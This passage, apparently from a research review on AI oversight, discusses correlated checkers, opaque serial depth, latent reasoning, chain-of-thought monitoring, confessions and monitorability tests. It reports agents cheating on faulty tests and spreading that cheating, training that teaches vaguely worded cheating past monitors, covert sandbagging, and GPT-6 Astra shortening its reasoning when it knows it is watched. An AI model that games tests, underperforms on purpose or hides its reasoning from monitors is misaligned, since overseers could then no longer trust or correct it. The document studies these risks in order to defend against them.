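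Other designs change the experts or the router. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) favours experts whose activations are sparse and so easier to read. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes experts that specialise in categories as specific as possessive pronouns, but its comparisons indicate that this specialisation comes from the training recipe, not the new router.

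### Three checkers with a shared blind spot

Separate parts can also check one another's work. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%. But if 30% of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, the figure is about

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)³ = 0.0303 ,

or 3%, thirty times as high. A fourth checker with the same blind spot would barely change this, because nearly all of the 3% comes from the shared cause. Halving the shared cause would roughly halve the total. As with spare girders in a bridge, the extra parts help only against failures that don't affect all of them at once.

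Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on the output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested 27 versions, written at two universities, on a million inputs. Each version was extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. After supporters of the method objected, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stressed that the experiment had examined only the independence of failures, which is one aspect of the method. Voting can still help when failures are partly independent, but nobody can calculate its benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

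It is also hard to prove that checkers are independent enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail, since joint failures would be too rare to measure. The subject is topical again because, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program.

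Language models make poor independent checkers if they have learned the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. The 30% in the calculation does not come from this paper, because it concerns how often checkers fail on the same case. The finding is still a problem for developers, because their most convenient checkers are other strong models from the same company.

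Checkers that start out independent can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents. In the main model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

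Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too, even though the cheats were nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked better. They kept the cheating rate in the networks to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%.

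The effect did not always appear. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. The agents were also doing the work rather than checking it, and a teammate's cheat gave them working code as well as a bad example. But checkers could influence each other in the same way whenever they can read each other's verdicts. It would be sensible to have each checker reach a verdict before seeing the others, and to keep rejected work out of the shared record.

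### When the rest of the model can rebuild a capability

Deleting a module has an advantage over any number of checkers because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing misuse. An auditor can also run the model with the module switched on and then off, and measure the difference. This test doesn't show how the module works, and it covers only the capabilities that the developer thought to route to a module.

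The harder problem is that the rest of the model can still predict text on a deleted topic. In GRAM's test on children's stories, one deleted topic still had a compute ratio of 0.61, meaning the model predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did 61% of the way through training. A model trained with those stories filtered out scored 0.65, so the cause was not knowledge leaking out of the deleted module. General skill with language is enough to predict much of a story on any topic. The ratio falls as models grow, but Roland and colleagues note that bigger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms.

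Ghosal and colleagues found the same thing with individual facts. After they switched off an article, the model could still answer some questions that only that article had covered. A model retrained without the article could too, presumably because the answers followed from other articles. This is harmless with encyclopedia facts, but it would be a serious problem if a model could work out from ordinary biology how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic concedes that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Deception is probably also hard to separate, since it relies on the same understanding of what people believe that a model needs for teaching or negotiating.

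A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is. Both their team and Roland's judged removal by how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model could help with a dangerous task. An auditor should therefore test the reduced model on the task itself, with the documents and tools a determined user would have.

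## Limiting what a model can compute between readable steps

Developers can limit what a model knows by deleting a module, and they can also limit how much it can work out before it has to write something down. This helps an overseer who reads the model's output, because a problem has less chance to develop before there is something new to inspect. The maximum length of the computation between one written token and the next depends on the architecture.

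### Why a transformer has to write things down

Nearly all language models are transformers, built from stacked layers of attention heads and MLPs. Information in a transformer can move up to the next layer or forward to a later token, but never back down. An attention head in layer 10 reads only what the layers below it have produced at earlier positions. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of its input.

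A line of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through written text. The model can still do many calculations at once within each step. For example, a network could multiply 1,024 numbers together in ten rounds by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. Another task is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a huge number that is hard to factor, and repeat this 1,000 times. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for this task, because each round starts from the previous answer. A model would have to write down intermediate results and continue from them.

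Writing meaningless tokens would not help. A thousand dots would let the model compute at more positions in parallel, but would not carry any intermediate results back to the first layer.

Like repeated squaring, some planning problems probably can't be compressed into a short computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) notes that, under widely believed conjectures, this is true of planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. If that carries over to real models, a transformer would struggle to do much planning without writing some of it down. That would be useful to overseers, who worry more about long hidden plans than about most other things a model might compute.

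### Counting the steps

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do between two readable steps. To measure it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the whole model as a circuit of very simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as the ReLU to a single number. Counting layers would be simpler, but a layer is hard to define, and an attention layer does more than a plain multiplication by weights.

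For a network that computes a function f, they define

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the longest path through C) ,

where C can be any circuit that computes f and is not enormously larger than the network itself. Without the size limit, a gigantic table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. To get the opaque serial depth, someone marks certain points as readable, such as the prompt and every written token. The paths then run only from one readable point to the next, and the longest of them sets the depth.

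Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, all at once (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps), which makes 3.

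The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 units instead of four, the additions would take ten steps instead of two, and the depth would be 25. The network would have more than a million weights instead of 24, so depth grows very slowly as a network gets wider. An extra hidden layer of four units would add 4 steps.

Real models follow the same pattern. For Google's Gemma 3 family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model's bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text's length adds only 20 steps to the bound.

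They also ran an automatic calculator on a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters in 28 layers. The result was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used a much shorter text for the mixture-of-experts design, but that explains little of the difference. Extra experts make a layer wider without making it deeper, so this popular way of building large models may also be fairly good for oversight.

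### How depth grows in other designs

Other architectures let a model build much longer chains of computation on results it hasn't written out. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of the activation vectors, T the number of tokens and S the number of unwritten reasoning steps. The formulas show how depth grows, without constant factors.

| Design | What the model carries forward unread | Growth of opaque serial depth |
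| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Nothing beyond one pass through the layers | L × (log T + log D) |
| Looped transformer | Results of earlier passes through the same layers | Depth of one loop × number of loops |
| Recurrent network | A running state, updated at every token | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The result of every reasoning step | L × S × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Anything stored in earlier sessions | No bound |

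In a recurrent network with L layers and T steps, a path can move up at most L times and forward at most T times, so it has at most about L + T stages. Latent reasoning feeds the top layer's output back into the bottom layer, so a path can pass through all the layers at every step, for about L × T stages. With 36 layers and 1,000 steps, the longest path has about 1,000 stages in the recurrent network and 36,000 in latent reasoning.

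Redwood Research has published a rule of thumb for ordinary transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂D + log₂T + 17) ,

with both logarithms rounded up. Its researchers allow slightly different basic operations, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Gemma bounds. A model shaped roughly like OpenAI's larger open one, with 36 layers, vectors of 2,880 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens, would have a depth of about 36 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 2,952.

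By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and its researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They also found that depth in open models has hardly grown in recent years, because developers have made models think longer by having them write more. With latent reasoning, the 36-layer example would pass 17,000 after six unwritten steps and reach about 3 million after 1,000.

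Unreadable memory removes the limit on how much a model can compute between readable steps, because the computation can continue from one conversation to the next. A model could read a stored vector, compute with it, and write back a new one for the next session. After 10,000 sessions, the current vector could be the product of 10,000 passes that nobody could read. If the memory is text, each note counts as a readable step, so the depth of unreadable computation stays at that of a single pass.

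Text diffusion models such as Steerling-8B also have the depth of a single pass if the partly filled text after each round counts as readable. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that these drafts may not lay out the reasoning the way a chain of thought often does.

### Limits of the measure

All these figures are upper bounds, since a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. The automatic calculator runs in seconds, whereas calculations by hand can take several hours, but the calculator's bounds for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to use the same method for both. A low bound is reassuring because the true depth can't be higher, but a high bound shows only that long unread computation may be possible.

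The bigger problem is deciding what counts as readable. If an auditor accepted the vectors in latent reasoning as readable because a tool could translate them into words, the depth of that design would drop to a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. They also suggest looking at what training rewarded, because a model that learned to use words from human writing will probably use them in roughly the usual sense.

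Redwood's researchers turn this second idea into a stricter rule. Text counts as readable only if the model first learned to imitate material that people can understand, it can output only tokens whose meanings came from that material, and nobody has modified it to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Natural language autoencoders write descriptions in English, but these would fail the rule if developers had trained the system hard to pack activations into them.

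But the rule deliberately ignores ordinary further training, even if it turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish. This lets developers easily calculate depth before training starts, which they can't do by testing, but the number won't change if the text stops being informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that a transformer can in principle hide information undetectably in normal-looking text. Developers therefore still need to test how much an overseer can learn from the text, which depends heavily on training.

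Depth also doesn't show what a model computes. Redwood's measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, an unusually high figure even though its long chain of steps involves very little computation, which the researchers consider a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi K3, whose extra depth comes from a recurrent component. Some harmful acts also require little depth. A model might need a long chain of reasoning to plan a complicated fraud, but not to falsely tell a user that a test had passed.

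### Reasoning in activations

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its activations without writing it as text. The best-known early version is Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024. Coconut feeds the model's final activation vector back in as the next input, instead of using it to choose a token as an ordinary model would. After several of these steps, the model switches back to writing tokens and gives its answer.

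This is attractive because a token carries very little information. Choosing one of 50,000 tokens conveys at most about 16 bits. A vector of 2,880 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, could hold about 46,000 bits, although a model would use far less than that. One vector can also represent several possible next steps, while a written token commits the model to one.

Later methods usually train the latent steps to imitate written ones. In CODI, one model learns to solve problems both with written steps and with a few latent vectors, and training pushes its activations just before the answer toward being similar in both cases. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector.

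Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested both methods on a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. These were the percentages it answered correctly:

| How the model reasons | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| Written steps | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| CODI | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 64.4 |

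In mathematics, latent reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the benefit of writing out the reasoning, and it needs far fewer steps, so each answer takes less compute. On the common-sense questions, answering immediately worked best, so there was no benefit for latent reasoning to preserve. The mathematics result is fairly encouraging for the method, but the problems take only a few lines of arithmetic, so it provides little evidence about tasks for which today's strongest models write thousands of tokens.

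### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

No leading laboratory has publicly confirmed releasing a model that does most of its reasoning in activations. The closest reported case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible.

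Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. A looped model runs its activations through the same layers more than once before it chooses a token. This lets a developer get more performance from a smaller and cheaper model. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens.

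OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the looping. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputes that the technique made the model's thoughts less transparent and says Astra's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this was not intentional.

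If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from latent reasoning. The largest Gemma 3 model is 2.6 times as deep as the smallest, and people generally regard them as the same kind of system. Looping isn't alarming in itself either, since a 60-layer model that runs its layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. But Redwood's researchers point out that even a doubling of depth equals years of growth in ordinary transformers, and a developer can add loops far more easily than it can train a much deeper network.

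OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People disagree about why. Redwood's researchers say the cause is unclear, but they consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts this. According to the introduction to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, Raschka's explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less of its reasoning. Luna, a sibling of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret.

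Raschka's explanation is plausible for the shorter reasoning but less convincing for the whole decline. OpenAI also found that Astra is better at controlling what it writes and less likely to include incriminating information, and training could cause both without any change in architecture. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart while OpenAI keeps the design private, and Redwood has proposed that companies disclose such details.

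Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that many critics worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki told critics that monitoring might well become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

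### Whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning

The economic case for latent reasoning is strong. Models now use a lot of computation to write out steps that no user reads, and Kahn notes that many businesses are complaining about the cost. If one laboratory could do the same work in a tenth of the steps, its competitors would be under pressure to follow. Laboratories could also give up readable reasoning gradually, by adding a loop to each generation of models, without ever making an obvious decision to do so. Small looped models with open weights already exist, including ByteDance's Ouro.

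Developers also have good technical reasons to keep using text. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning for models to imitate, but no similar collection of latent thoughts exists. CODI and SIM-CoT both depend on written steps for training, and their accuracy in mathematics is still lower than with written reasoning. Training on latent steps is also slower, because each step can't start until the previous one has finished, whereas a transformer can learn from every position in a written text at the same time.

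Developers also use chains of thought. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, relied largely on them. A company that gave them up would make its models harder to debug, so it would probably want a substantial gain in return.

The experts whom AISI interviewed for its May 2026 review disagreed about whether latent architectures will become dominant. The evidence so far suggests a partial change. Moderate looping takes little extra compute and apparently works in frontier models, while full latent reasoning has been tried mainly on small models and simple problems. But a method that made full latent reasoning competitive on hard tasks could change this within a generation or two of models, and a laboratory that found one might not publish it.

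### Monitoring a model that doesn't write its steps

Losing the written steps matters less if an overseer can get the same information another way. Ferreira and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by asking their small models each question twice, once normally and once with a remark from the user that revealed the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if the remark made it switch to that answer. A monitor then had to detect these cases from the second run alone. The original models used hints too unevenly for a fair comparison, so the researchers trained all of them to use hints more often.

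They scored each monitor by how often it rated a random case of hint use above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The scores below are averages over versions that relied on hints to different degrees. The "new" columns use questions from a different collection than the monitor's training questions.

| Model and monitor | Mathematics | New mathematics | Common sense | New common sense |
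| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written steps, monitor reads the text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps, probe on activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, probe on activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, probe on activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The text was very useful in mathematics because a model that relied on the hint usually contradicted its own working. Its answer disagreed with its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it didn't rely on the hint. On the common-sense questions, a model could easily write a plausible argument for whatever answer the user had suggested, and a comparable mismatch appeared in only 26% of cases. When the researchers created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

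For the latent models, the researchers also translated the vectors into tokens with the logit lens, a tool that applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation. In mathematics, this often produced numbers from the calculation, and a monitor that read them did almost as well as one that read written steps. On the common-sense questions, the translations were mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder did no better, and on those questions it wrote a sentence beginning with "People" for every vector.

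Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model writes its reasoning. Their results support this for questions similar to those the monitors were trained on. But on new common-sense questions, the probes' scores fell by 0.17 and 0.25 for the latent models and by only 0.05 for the model that wrote its steps, and the SIM-CoT probe was barely better than guessing. This matters for oversight because real misbehaviour may not resemble the training examples.

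The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled cases of the exact behaviour they were meant to detect. An overseer who reads a chain of thought can notice something that nobody had thought to label, and the experiment did not test that. It also did not test the main argument for monitoring text, that a model must write out its steps when a task is hard enough, because the problems were short and the model had only 1 billion parameters. The study is a good reason to build probes for latent models before anyone needs them, but it does little to justify giving up written reasoning.

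### Memory and weights that change in use

The AISI review, *Loss of Oversight*, includes these changes in architecture among more than twenty distinct ways in which oversight could degrade. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues identified these pathways from the 25 interviews, a literature review and their own analysis, and rated the likelihood and severity of each for the period before AI fully automates AI research. In a forum post about the review, Taylor (2026) explains its main conclusion that any single pathway is uncertain, but together they make a decline in oversight likely unless developers intervene. This conclusion rests on structured judgement rather than measurement, and the experts disagreed about several of the pathways.

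The review treats chain of thought as currently the most informative signal for monitoring, but one under significant pressure. Watching only a model's actions catches obviously harmful ones but little else. Tools that read activations are promising, but the more advanced ones aren't mature enough to make up for losing chain of thought. Taylor personally considers the general growth in models' abilities the biggest problem and thinks some narrower threats may be easier to prevent.

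Memory is one of those narrower threats, and it has received much less attention than Astra's looping. Today's systems mostly store notes and communicate with each other in text, so an investigator can read what one session left for the next. According to the review, future systems might store vectors instead, or keep updating their weights between sessions. Agents could also exchange vectors. Computation could then continue across sessions and between agents without producing text that an investigator could read.

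Weights that change in use would also undermine inspection before release. At present, an auditor can examine a version of a model and reasonably assume that customers will get the same one. If the model kept learning after release, each customer's copy would gradually diverge from the one the auditor approved. Probes trained on the original might stop working, and someone would have to decide how often to reinspect each copy.

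## Training models to reason readably and report truthfully

An architecture can force a model to write down its intermediate steps, but training determines what the model writes. If developers try to improve oversight by rewarding a model whenever its reasoning passes inspection, the model earns the same reward for behaving well as for misbehaving in a way the inspector misses.

Suppose a model learns to write code through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. A fair attempt earns 0.5 on average because the tasks are hard. Cheating earns 1, but a monitor reads the chain of thought and deducts 1 if it finds a plan to cheat. If the monitor catches 90% of openly stated plans and 20% of vaguely worded ones, open cheating earns 0.1 on average and vague cheating earns 0.8. Training will favour vague cheating once the model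 happens to try it. Fair attempts would earn the most only if the monitor caught more than half of the vague plans.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its chain of thought can make those statements disappear while the bad behaviour continues.

### Constraints and rewarded detectors

Developers can instead build a constraint on every computation into the model. When OpenAI trained its sparse models, the algorithm set nearly all the weights to zero after each update, regardless of the model's behaviour. A concept bottleneck and the written token between two passes of a transformer impose similar constraints. Because the constraint isn't part of the reward, the model can't increase its reward by appearing to satisfy it.

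Rewarding a model for passing a detector is riskier because every detector makes mistakes, and each time a bad attempt gets past it, training makes similar attempts more likely. This also makes the detector's results less useful as evidence. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks, and its reasoning looks clean in 10% of those cases and in 95% of honest ones. If the chain of thought looks clean, the chance that the model cheated is only 2.6%. If training raises the share of cheating cases with clean reasoning to 90%, that chance rises to 19%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from reading the text.

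Structural constraints can fail too, because they fix the form of a computation but not its meaning. A "sports" concept can carry information about gender, and ordinary-looking text could in principle carry a hidden message. These failures are somewhat less dangerous because they arise when the extra information helps with the task, rather than when it makes the model look innocent. But if a developer starts to penalise particular concepts or phrases, the constrained part also becomes a detector whose output affects the model's reward.

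Developers can also use a detector without making its output part of the reward. Ward and colleagues used theirs to decide which neurons training could update after an attempt. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an industry body's brief, suggests using monitorability scores to choose between algorithms, data and architectures. This still favours models that happen to fool the test, but choosing the best of eight designs creates far fewer chances for this to happen than rewarding millions of attempts would.

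### Leaving the chain of thought alone

The simplest policy is to reward only answers and actions, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum gives similar advice. It also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought, because publication would tempt them to tidy up the text. Keeping the chains of thought private protects their value as evidence but gives outside auditors less to examine.

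The Forum allows for exceptions such as process supervision, which rewards a model for each sound step instead of only for the final answer. This might make models safer, but it may require training the chain of thought directly. The Forum accepts that future research could justify using it even if it makes monitoring somewhat less effective.

Companies have struggled to follow even the simple policy of keeping chains of thought from graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that some of its grader models had access to the chains of thought of models in training. An automatic scan of past training runs revealed the error. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed chains of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Opus 4.6 and two other Claude models.

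OpenAI concluded that its error probably did little harm. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised.

The remaining concern is about rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked down only those attempts, the penalty would have affected 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in either of OpenAI's checks. But training runs are now so large that even this share might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. Such a model's reasoning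 would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but the company would have lost an early warning about its goals.

The policy would not fully protect the chain of thought even if nobody made mistakes. Rewarding a model's outputs can change how it reasons, because the same weights produce both. Developers also train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model could inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. The reviewer thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading.

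### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding readable text is less dangerous when the developer can check the answer independently. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate but began solving each problem in several ways at once, and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

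The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how convincing a solution is. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The researchers tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns its reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky one for convincing it with incorrect solutions.

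The next verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions as well, so it learns from its predecessor's mistakes. The most effective reward was

R = s × (V − V̄) if V is above V̄, and −1 otherwise,

where V is the verifier's score, V̄ is the average score for that problem, and s is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and −1 if it doesn't. If V is 2 and V̄ is 0.5, a helpful prover earns 1.5 for a correct solution and −1.5 for an incorrect one. A persuasive wrong answer therefore costs it more than an unconvincing one.

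This is still a rewarded detector, but the prover can't earn a positive reward in its helpful role with a wrong answer, however persuasive. The researchers also tried removing that check and rewarding provers only for convincing the verifier. They counted this attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which happened in the early rounds against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Later and larger verifiers took longer to fool.

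By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as before, and the solutions were correct much more often. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. It recovered part of that loss in later rounds.

The relative size of the two models also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the low end of that range, while a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that people found hard to read. The researchers did not rule out poor settings as the cause. If the lower limit is real, people and small models might not be able to check much more capable models this way.

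This training also has a narrower purpose than monitoring, which is to make a solution easy to check regardless of how the model reached it. It also relies on an answer key, which developers have for school mathematics but not for a model's intentions. To avoid the loss of accuracy, Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting the model reason freely and then write a separate solution for the checker. Its private reasoning could stay efficient, and the main drawback would be the extra text.

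### Confessions

OpenAI applied a similar separation to honesty in December 2025. After a model answers, it writes a report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions or took any improper shortcuts. Training rewards the confession for being honest, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer.

The separation removes the main incentive to lie. Suppose a model has gained 1 point for its answer by cheating, and can gain another for its confession. A grader recognises 80% of false confessions, and when it does, the model loses only the second point.

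| Rule | Average total for a true confession | Average total for a false one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The confession can't affect the answer's reward | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| Admitting a cheat forfeits the answer's reward | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

Under the first rule, lying would not earn the model more reward even if the grader missed every lie. A penalty on the chain of thought works more like the second rule, because it reduces the model's reward for being open.

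Training a model to confess still depends on a grader to detect dishonest confessions, and the model is rewarded based on the grader's judgement. If the grader is easy to fool, the model may learn to admit small faults and leave out serious ones, or to confess to things it didn't do. A model also can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. Confession doesn't remove the misbehaviour, which still earns reward, so developers have to act on what they learn. If they use the confessions to correct the model, they could bring back the incentive to hide misbehaviour, though less directly.

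Nobody knows how well this honesty would persist outside training. The experts AISI interviewed for its May review disagreed about whether training a model to support oversight carries over to real use. Confessions are most useful when an auditor can check some of them against logs, because a model that confesses reliably in those cases is somewhat more believable in the others.

### Measuring monitorability

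Developers need to measure whether a model's reasoning stays informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several leading laboratories, including Pachocki of OpenAI, called oversight through a model's reasoning promising but fragile. They asked developers to evaluate and report how well that reasoning can be monitored, a request Constantin (2026) recalls in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

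OpenAI's Guan and colleagues presented a set of tests in December 2025 and released most of them the following April. The tests measure how accurately a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, which is different from faithfulness. If a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, its chain of thought isn't completely faithful, but any competent monitor can follow it. Guan and colleagues consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

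They use three types of test:

- Intervention tests change the input, for instance by adding a hint. If the model's behaviour changes, the monitor has to recognise the influence in its reasoning.
- Process tests use problems with known routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

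The main score, g-mean², is the square of a geometric mean, which for a simple yes-or-no test is

g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of other cases cleared) .

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest attempts scores 0.72. If a model cheats once in 100 attempts, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time but scores 0.

Intervention tests need to account for cases where the model would have behaved the same way without the intervention. If a model chooses the hinted answer 50% of the time with a hint and 20% of the time without it, the hint accounts for only 30 of the 50 percentage points. A monitor can't reasonably be expected to find the hint's influence in the other 20.

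These small differences can be misleading. During one large training run, OpenAI's score on a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to fall because the model had mostly stopped underperforming, which left the monitor little to detect. The researchers now split their 30 samples with the hint and 30 without into two parts, using one to check that the effect is real and the other to calculate the score. They report no result if too few problems pass the check. The apparent decline disappeared with this correction.

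The December study also found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can therefore match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but it takes more compute. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while one that uses 25 billion needs 8,000. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the smaller model needs twice as much. It also has to write eight times as many tokens in sequence, and the monitor has to read them all. A developer might accept this for an agent with access to important systems, but probably not for ordinary questions.

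How easily a chain of thought can be monitored depends on more than its length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a version that generates text by diffusion. The diffusion version wrote shorter chains of thought on every test but was about as monitorable.

### Monitorability in the newest models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning text as reassuring. A model that can't follow an instruction to change what it writes there will probably struggle to hide a plan there too. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had much more control. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the figures from Astra's system card, the safety report that comes with a new model. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking successfully controlled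 what it wrote 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%.

Astra's reasoning is also less likely to reveal its wrongdoing. When the model knew a monitor was reading its reasoning, it could shorten it disproportionately while doing something wrong. Prompting it to be more monitorable did not help. OpenAI also concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

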